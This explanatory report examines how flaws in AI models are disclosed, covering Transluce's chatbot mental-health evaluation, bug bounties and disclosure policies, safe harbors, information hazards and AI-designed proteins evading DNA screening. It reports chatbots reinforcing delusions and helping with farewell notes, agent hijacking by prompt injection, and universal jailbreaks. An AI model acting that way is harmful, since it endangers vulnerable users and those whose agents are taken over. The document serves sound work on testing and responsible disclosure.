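Being named may have made the difference, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs at the time of the first audit, so their improvement since then is unknown. The published figures are compatible with Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women having started at 50% or at 32%, to take two hypothetical values. If it had started at 50%, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without any public criticism, about as much as at the least improved of the named companies. If it had started at 32%, it would have barely changed, and the case for naming companies would look much stronger.

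The improvement may have other explanations. Software companies update their products regularly, and these three may have been preparing new versions before the audit. They were also a small sample, not chosen at random. Some of the gain could reflect work aimed at the benchmark itself, because the companies knew how the auditors had tested them. The largest improvement came in the group the audit had highlighted, which suggests that the audit had an effect, but that group also had the most room to improve.

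The result for Amazon and Kairos is also relevant to the claim that developers learn from findings about their rivals. Both could have read Gender Shades and tested their own products, yet months later their error rates for darker-skinned women were still high. Either they had learned little or their error rates had been even higher before. In the abstract of a 2023 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini still wrote that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

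### Transluce's mental-health evaluation

A chatbot's reply to someone in distress is harder to grade than a classifier's guess about a photograph, which is either right or wrong. The same chatbot may also reply differently the next time. Transluce tried to deal with both problems in an evaluation it published on 31 August 2026. The evaluation covered 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

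Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed as difficult edge cases. Software played these users in more than 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant on average. Automated judges then scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the others, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also used human labels, among other methods, to check the simulated users and the judges.

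The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Even if the two closest rates, 36% and 69%, each came from only 50 independent conversations, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 14 to 52 percentage points.

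Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a crisis as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes to relatives. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, so a model might recommend support and then supply what the user asked for. A test that only checked for a crisis hotline number would have passed such a reply. The Chinese models did worse overall and rarely pointed users to human help, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

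The comparison between old and new models is incomplete. By the time of the tests, the older models were available only through an interface for software developers and no longer in the consumer apps, where they may have had different safeguards. Nobody can now measure how GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have treated the same simulated users. For current models, Transluce could compare the apps with the developer interface because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. The apps were generally no safer than the interface, apart from showing banners with links to support services.

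The evaluation also could not have caused the improvement, which came before it. Developers may have been responding to lawsuits, news coverage, earlier research or their own tests, and the figures do not show which. Publication did let outsiders see that newer models were safer in these tests, and where they still failed.

Along with its scores, Transluce released the transcripts, more than a million judging results, the descriptions of the simulated users and the grading rules. A second dataset describes how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health topics, without exposing individuals. Transluce also published a template of its legal agreements with the three companies and a statement of the conditions it worked under. It discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI 6%, as unrestricted personal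 donations, and that no developer has paid it for an evaluation. Readers who suspect that Transluce favoured Claude can check the transcripts.

This matters for another objection to publication, that a weak finding can damage a company unfairly. Readers can easily mistake a figure such as 36% for the share of real conversations that go wrong, but it comes from simulated users whom Transluce often made difficult on purpose. Automated graders also make mistakes. OpenAI found that one had failed Claude for giving a landlord lawful advice. As remedies, defenders of publication propose letting other researchers repeat the test and giving the developer a chance to respond.

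The delusion study is fairly easy to repeat. The researchers sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in November and December 2025, and their supplementary material explains the prompts in full. Only one of the 450 replies is missing, because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day. A fixed script treats every model alike, but the simulated man cannot react to a model's replies, whereas Transluce's users can. If both methods found the same weakness in a model, its developer would find it hard to attribute the result to the test's design.

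Axios printed responses from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, adding the last two after it first published the story. None disputed the results. OpenAI called the results encouraging, and Anthropic said reports of this kind are useful for showing where its safeguards hold up. A comment in a news story is a modest remedy for a mistaken finding, though, because many readers will already have seen the headline. A developer that sees the transcripts before publication can point out a grading error in time for it to be corrected.

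### Google's automatic disclosure rule

Publication can also follow a standing rule instead of case-by-case decisions. Google runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. *Expanding Transparency* announces that Google will automatically publish some of the reports it receives on or after 1 December 2026. A report must have earned at least $10,000, and Google must have fixed the fault at least 30 days earlier and issued the reward and notified the researcher at least 7 days earlier. The rule excludes reports from special events or grants, which may involve unreleased products.

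Suppose Google fixed a fault on 20 January 2027 and issued the reward on 25 February. The 30 days after the fix would end on 19 February and the 7 days after the reward would end on 4 March, so the earliest date for publication would be 4 March. The researcher can stay anonymous and propose edits, and Google will remove private information.

Google expects published reports to give other researchers ideas and to help people and AI agents find bugs. It would also benefit from better reports, because it now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 and the average report is three times as long. The programme for its Chrome browser already publishes every reported security vulnerability after a delay.

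Because the fix comes first, a method copied from a published report should no longer work, at least on an updated product. But under this rule, a fault that Google never fixes will never become public. The announcement does not mention flaws in AI models, and the rule would suit many of them badly. It is hard to say when a developer has fixed sycophancy, for example, and the 30 days cannot begin without that date.

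Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in many companies' products. It will publish the details of a vulnerability 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not it has been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team used to allow another 30 days for users to install a patch. It dropped the extra month because language models help attackers quickly turn a patch into a working exploit, so the delay could give users a false sense of secrecy. The bounty rule keeps a 30-day wait after the fix. The wait probably matters less for a fault on Google's own servers, where a single repair protects every user.

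## The case for telling developers first

Under Project Zero's 90-day rule, the vendor learns of a flaw first, and the public learns of it on a date the vendor doesn't control. People who want a similar arrangement for AI models think the developer should have time to add a safeguard before attackers hear of the flaw. They also want a deadline, because a developer that controls the date may put off disclosure indefinitely.

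Suppose a developer needs ten days to block one way of hijacking its agent. If the finder publishes immediately, anyone who reads the report can try the attack during those ten days. If the finder tells only the developer, an attacker has to discover the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 1% a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, there is about a 10% chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the fix arrives. The chance rises to 45% if the fix takes 60 days and 60% if it takes 90. Secrecy therefore protects users less the longer the fix takes, and a head start does little good if the developer doesn't use it to fix the flaw.

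A publication deadline gives the developer a reason to use the embargo to fix the flaw. Repairs take money and engineers' time, while users bear most of the risk of waiting, so a company with no deadline can keep postponing them. A deadline tells the company when customers and reporters will start asking why the flaw hasn't been fixed. During the embargo, some people will keep using a product they might have stopped using if they had known about the flaw. Supporters accept this when a fix is likely to come soon.

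### The ChatGPT Agent case

In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

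CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI told the public about it on 12 September, less than two months after releasing the product. On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the collaboration and said CAISI's work had led to security improvements.

The conditions for a quick fix were close to ideal. CAISI had a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, early access to the product and a team of specialists whom OpenAI had good reason to take seriously. An unknown researcher reporting through a web form might have waited much longer for an answer. The vulnerabilities were partly ordinary software faults, which are easier to repair than a model's behaviour. Because OpenAI acted so quickly, the case supports giving developers a head start but provides no evidence about whether deadlines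 work.

Private companies find such flaws too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that researchers at the security firm Radware found a weakness in Deep Research, another ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed it by the time the news came out in September 2025.

### Transluce's disclosure policy

Evaluators who find a flaw without such an agreement must decide for themselves whom to tell and how long to wait. Transluce set out its own rules in a policy dated 27 August 2026, four days before it published its mental-health evaluation. The policy, designed to be consistent with the AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluators, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

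For Transluce, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to gain meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near term. There must also be a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Ordinary software vulnerabilities usually qualify. So do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as severe ones involving hacking or biology, and universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. This category is broader than the usual security meaning of "vulnerability", because a universal jailbreak may not endanger anyone's data or servers.

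Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws in models, such as sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hate speech, poor responses to mental illness, and behaving differently when they detect a test.

Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the affected system is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before publishing. The two sides can agree on a longer wait only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. When Transluce reasonably believes the flaw is transferable, meaning that it also works on other developers' models, it may, but does not have to, send the details to those developers and to companies that host the affected systems.

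There is no standard notice period for behavioural flaws, and the developer may get no notice at all. Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the developer is likely to fix it within a reasonable time. It also considers whether secrecy would protect the public or mainly keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

The policy allows five exceptions:

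- **Information hazard.** Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making dangerous biological or chemical materials. It is especially likely to do so for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may also give the developer more detail than the public.
- **Evaluation integrity.** Transluce tries to give developers examples they can reproduce, but it may keep back some of the prompts that trigger a flaw. It can then use these to check whether a developer has fixed the flaw or only blocked the examples it saw.
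- **Developers that don't cooperate.** A developer may get no advance notice if it has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or if it has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** In exchange for special access, Transluce may sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) or other terms that prevent it from following the policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.
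- **Privacy.** Transluce may remove sensitive personal information that it comes across during testing.

The exception for binding agreements could undo much of the rest, because the most thorough tests often require access that only the developer can give, and the developer can demand secrecy in return.

The following invented case shows how the rules could work for a universal jailbreak in a public model from a developer called A.

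| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2027 | −7 | Transluce finds the jailbreak, reproduces it and classes it as a security vulnerability. |
| 1 March | 0 | Transluce notifies A and sends examples, but keeps some prompts back. |
| 4 March | 3 | Tests suggest that the jailbreak also works on a model from developer B. Transluce notifies B and a cloud company that hosts A's model. |
| 5 April | 35 | A installs a new filter. It blocks the examples A received, but a fifth of the prompts that Transluce kept back still work. |
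| 20 April | 50 | A shows Transluce its progress and asks for two more weeks. Transluce agrees. |
| 30 April | 60 | The original limit passes. Transluce would have published by now if A had made no effort. |
| 14 May | 74 | Transluce publishes the failure rates and the state of the fix, without the prompts. |

B hears three days after A, so it would have 57 days before the original limit. The policy counts from the notice to the affected "developer(s)" and doesn't specify whether each developer gets its own 60 days. If B got a full 60, publication would have to wait until at least 3 May, and each further developer Transluce found would push the date back again.

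### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Transluce's policy governs the people who find flaws. Developers can offer them bug bounties in return for reports, but until recently developers paid only for conventional security faults. When Anthropic began testing payments for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal programme that paid independent researchers for safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

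OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. As of late 2025, OpenAI told researchers not to use it to report problems with a model's behaviour, saying these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate, public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Much of it concerns agents. Researchers can report third-party text, such as a web page, that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. They can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, or that takes some other action that could plausibly cause material harm.

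The programme also covers outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, including details of how its models reason, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. Flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty instead. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI must also be able to address a reported issue through clear steps, because the company pays for bug fixes, not general product improvements. SecurityWeek puts the maximum reward at $7,500.

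A report of agent hijacking qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule is useful because staff can confirm such an attack in a few attempts and quickly see whether a fix has stopped it. But the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. An attack that works 20% of the time will hijack about 2,000 agents if the attacker puts it where 10,000 will read it.

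The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks that succeed about half the time, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has only a 62% chance of working at least five times in ten independent attempts. One with a true rate of 40% should fail the test but has a 37% chance of passing it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts, so a careful finder would run far more than ten.

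Jailbreaks are outside the public programme. OpenAI's examples are a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language and one that produces information anybody could find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and there are discrete steps to fix them.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in private. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to look for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The first to succeed would get $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer that September and added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* followed in April 2026 with five questions.

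On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned these campaigns into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. That is nearly seven times the top reward SecurityWeek reported for the public programme. OpenAI evidently considers these jailbreaks serious, and presumably keeps them out of the public programme so it can choose who looks for them.

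### Safe harbors for people who test models

People who test a model uninvited may break its developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), none of the seven leading developers they studied offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, and AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

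HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. Organisations that adopt them promise to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised. They also promise not to take legal action over that testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbor covers testing of behaviour particular to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways past safeguards. HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers conventional security research, and an organisation can adopt either one without the other.

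HackerOne's guidance also states that the organisation shouldn't decide alone what good faith means. If it disagrees with the researcher, both should look to established best practice. The organisation can't withdraw protection from research that has already qualified. Research done for extortion doesn't count as good faith.

These promises are voluntary, and only HackerOne's customers can make them. They cover only systems that the organisation making them owns or controls. If a researcher tests one company's chatbot and another company built the underlying model, the researcher may have no protection against the model's developer beyond the first company's support if the developer sues. The promises also don't change a bounty's scope, so a researcher could be legally safe when reporting a jailbreak and still earn nothing for it.

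A private promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives biased answers may not be doing security research. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, she also says a copyright ruling sometimes leaves these researchers in a legal grey area. The gap she describes is real, although HackerOne sells testing services and benefits when more companies invite testers.

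State laws have not filled the gap in legal protection for researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard safe-harbor terms, examined ten bills on advanced AI models in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that all ten regulate large developers and that none creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable. But none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model.

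Disclose.io is mainly concerned about the bills' indirect effect on security researchers, who increasingly use AI models to test other systems with the owners' permission. A legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse these researchers' requests, and most of the bills give developers no reason to ask whether a researcher has permission. A Michigan bill, for example, covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" without distinguishing attackers from authorised testers.

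Connecticut's definition is better because access counts as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorised or exceeds the authorisation given. But the law does not stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The bills that mention cyberattacks concern catastrophes that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also refused many hacking requests before anyone drafted these bills. It is easier to show that there is no safe harbor than to show any change in how often models refuse.

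### What the programmes leave out

Critics of telling developers first can point out that the official channels exclude many problems. OpenAI's November 2025 policy on CVE numbers leaves out jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of behaviour or content. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their outputs. Someone who reports a chatbot for flattering users or reinforcing their delusions would probably earn nothing under OpenAI's safety programme, because no discrete step would fix the problem. An outsider who received the answers that alarmed Relman might have the same difficulty.

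Both companies accept reports of such flaws by other routes. OpenAI has a form for problems with model behaviour, and as of late 2025 its security policy gave safe harbor to people who research these problems within its rules. Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks and other safety concerns by email. But these routes offer the finder less than a bounty does. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under its disclosure policy within three business days, but it isn't clear that this covers safety concerns sent by email.

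The companies have a reasonable argument for a narrow scope. Staff can usually test whether an attack hijacks an agent and then confirm that a change has stopped it. If OpenAI paid for every bad answer, it would get a very large number of reports about isolated errors it already expects. This justifies excluding a single rude reply, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a well-documented pattern, such as a model reinforcing delusions at a high rate across hundreds of conversations.

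Bounties are therefore a poor guide to which flaws matter. This is a weaker objection to telling developers first, because a finder can send a private report and choose a publication date without a bounty. Transluce's policy doesn't depend on the developer having a bounty programme. However, researchers who need the money or legal protection may look mainly for flaws that developers will pay for.

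### Confidentiality without an end date

Some programmes take private reports but restrict the publication that is supposed to follow. OpenAI's three biology campaigns put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under NDAs, and the permanent programme also requires participants to sign one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak they found without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it.

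There are good reasons to keep the prompts confidential. A jailbreak for biological questions could help someone do serious harm, and a prompt that one filter now blocks may show an attacker how to write another. But the agreements also cover information that participants could share without helping anyone write a new jailbreak, such as how many universal jailbreaks they had found and how long each went unfixed. Under the current terms, the developer decides whether to make even that public, and it has an obvious interest in sharing the good results.

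The rules for ordinary vulnerabilities are looser but still leave the developer in control. In late 2025 OpenAI's security bounty required finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. A finder who had heard nothing by then still had no permission to publish.

Anthropic asks finders to tell no one what they found until it has given written notice, and it sets no time limit. It also says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. If Anthropic never sent the notice, a finder would have to choose between publishing and keeping the safe harbor, which covers only people who follow the policy and act in good faith, in Anthropic's "sole determination". HackerOne's guidance advises against this kind of one-sided decision.

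The programmes' confidentiality terms can therefore stop researchers from publishing, but the terms don't show how often this happens, since developers might agree to most requests to publish. A deadline like Transluce's largely solves the problem for finders who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. For those who have, the agreement would need to set a date after which they could describe the flaw in general terms.

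### When no fix is available

An embargo is meant to give the developer time to act, though for some flaws there may be nothing useful to do. Time can help with agent hijacking, even though the general problem remains unsolved. OpenAI took one business day to fix what CAISI reported, though it has called prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, an open challenge that it expects to work on "for years to come".

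The two facts are compatible because a developer can often block a particular attack long before it can remove the weakness behind it. Sixty days may be plenty to block one way of hijacking an agent, but an embargo that lasted until nobody could hijack agents at all might never end. The same is true of many jailbreaks. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its biological safeguards, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

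Some repairs are much larger. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. A developer making a repair that large could easily need more than 60 days, which Transluce's provision for an agreed extension would allow.

Transluce's policy is less clear about a dangerous flaw that nobody can fix. Its definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so a universal jailbreak without one would seem not to qualify, even though the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example. Transluce would then have to decide case by case whether to give notice and when to publish, or withhold details as an information hazard.

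During the embargo, the developer of an open-weight model can correct the next version and hosting companies can add filters. But any attack the finder publishes on the sixtieth day will still work on copies that people have already downloaded.

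## The case for withholding findings when no safeguard exists

Publishing a flaw after sixty days makes sense if the developer has used that time to protect people. But some flaws have no fix and no outside defence. Some researchers think the finder should keep the dangerous part of such a flaw private until a fix or defence exists. They argue that publishing it sooner would help attackers without giving defenders any way to respond.

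### Bostrom's account of information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its usual name, "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom lists several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared physicist may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and rivals who hear that someone has succeeded learn that the effort is worth making. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find a good one, and he can skip much of that search if a report points to the weakest defences.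 This is awkward for people who test AI models, because their job is to find the weakest defences.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information usually does more good than harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

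The case for withholding a finding about an AI model therefore holds only if the information could help someone cause serious harm, that person is unlikely to get it elsewhere soon, and defenders cannot use it to prevent more harm than it causes. People who accept these conditions still disagree about particular findings. Palacios, who doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions, would presumably see less reason to withhold them.

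### Existence, severity, method and data

A finder can withhold some parts of a finding and publish the rest. Suppose a tester discovers that an open-weight model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory task once someone disables its refusals. The tester could withhold the flaw's existence, its severity (how much the model helps, and whom), the method of disabling the refusals, or the data (the model's answers).

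Hiding the existence of the flaw is the most drastic choice and the only one that fully avoids an attention hazard. But people who don't know about the flaw can't prepare for an attack, and another developer may release a model with the same flaw. Hiding the severity leaves officials and hospitals unable to judge how much preparation is worthwhile. Attackers usually need the method and the data most, and most readers can do without them. Transluce's exception for information hazards mainly concerns such details.

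Whether to name the product is a separate decision. Relman withheld the names of both the chatbot and the pathogen. Naming a hosted chatbot mostly helps the public hold the company to account. If the model is open-weight, attackers can also use the name to find the right file to download, but companies that host copies need the name to take them down.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have proposed a procedure for making these choices. Their working paper, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), has not been peer reviewed. They propose scoring a project on two five-point scales, one for the probability of harm and one for its impact. Together, the scores place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can go ahead without restriction. Riskier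 work can continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation would stop the project. The scoring happens before, during and after the research, and an independent reviewer oversees the judgements.

Researchers using the grid have to write down why they think something is dangerous, so a reviewer can dispute their reasons. But the scores are still estimates, and nobody has a good record of biological attacks to base the probability on, so two careful scientists could place the same finding in different categories.

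### A warning about drug-discovery software

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that a risk existed and how severe it was, but withheld specifics. The software they used helps chemists find new medicines, partly by predicting which molecules would be toxic so that chemists can avoid them. For a conference on threats from new technology, they used it to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including some known chemical weapons. They did this only on a computer and made none of the molecules.

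The researchers did not publish the list of new candidate molecules. A reader could learn that the risk existed and roughly how quickly the software produced its results, but would have to repeat the work to get them.

How much protection this gave is debatable. In Bostrom's terms, the researchers withheld a data hazard, the list of molecules, but published an idea hazard, the idea behind the experiment. A chemist skilled enough to make a dangerous molecule might well have been able to rebuild the experiment from that idea, since similar software and data were available to many researchers. However, a molecule predicted to be toxic is not yet a weapon, because someone would still have to make and handle it. Nobody could withdraw every copy of such software, so the main remedy was for the people who built and sold it to think about access before releasing more. They could do that without the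 list of molecules, but only if someone warned them of the risk.

### How researchers handled a gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the genes of a dangerous toxin or pathogen. In late 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools could redesign a hazardous protein so that the software would no longer recognise its gene. The tools could do this, and some were open source, so no developer could recall them. But the researchers could ask the makers of the screening software to fix it.

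In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The team followed a practice from computer security and delayed publication until the makers of the screening software had fixed their products and DNA companies had widely adopted the new versions. The results appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

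The team created more than 70,000 DNA sequences for altered versions of 72 proteins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The DNA screening software often recognised the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Before the repair, one product flagged only about 23% of the altered versions.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the repair, the products flagged an average of 97% of the altered versions that computer models rated more likely to work like the original protein. This average across products covers only a subset of the sequences, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 23%, which describes one product. eWeek gives an average of 72% after the upgrades, probably because it counts more of the sequences, including many that would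 be unlikely to work. The repair clearly improved detection, but these figures do not show exactly how much.

A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Software that flagged every order would catch all the dangerous ones but would not help a company tell them from harmless ones. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a review of such tests, describes a separate study of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences. On average, 34% of BLAST's results wrongly indicated a similarity to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. That study did not test the repaired products, but it shows why a company needs to know about false alarms as well as detection rates before deciding how strict to make its screening.

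The same group later tested four repaired products on altered sequences split into smaller pieces. Two already detected the pieces reliably, and upgraded versions of the other two did better, according to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The researchers still urged companies to develop other kinds of screening, because AI design tools will keep improving. A repair like this can justify publishing one finding, but what to do about later findings remains a separate decision.

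The original danger may have been limited. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. One successful attempt could still matter, but if attempts are that rare, ten months of secrecy probably exposed few people to an attack they could otherwise have prevented.

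### Tiered access to the remaining data

Some of the material was still unsafe to publish after the repair, because someone could use the altered sequences and the code that produced them to look for versions that the software still misses. Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that others could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

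The team chose tiered access, in which a person's purpose and qualifications determine how much they can see. Anyone can read the paper. The more sensitive data and code are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls a neutral third party. IBBIS sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers request access by giving their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

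IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft paid for an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely. The company says it knows of no earlier case in which a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This arrangement addresses doubts about secret evidence better than asking readers to trust the finder, because a sceptical biologist can apply for the sequences and check the results. But an applicant who finds a mistake may need to explain it using material covered by the non-disclosure terms. IBBIS also depends on money from Microsoft, whose research it guards, although an endowment gives the company less influence than a grant it could cancel each year.

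Other researchers want to apply tiers before anyone builds a dangerous tool. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that developers match access to the level of risk. It also wants funders to offer developers free or cheap computing if they follow suitable procedures. Without that help, a small university laboratory may find it easiest to put its model online for anyone to download. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. Such limits would come too late for data people have already copied, but could cover new data from the start.

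### Restricted access to models that can hack

In the DNA case, the researchers controlled the dangerous data. When the hazard is a model's skill, the developer can restrict access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in different ways in 2026 for models that were unusually good at hacking.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies and organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. In a published assessment of the model's hacking skills, Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and described a few that vendors had already patched. It withheld the details of the unpatched ones, which made up more than 99% of the total.

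For some of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the document's contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written it by April. This prevents a company from inventing a finding and backdating it. Before the release, the hash does not show that the vulnerability is real or serious.

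OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to its advanced hacking abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

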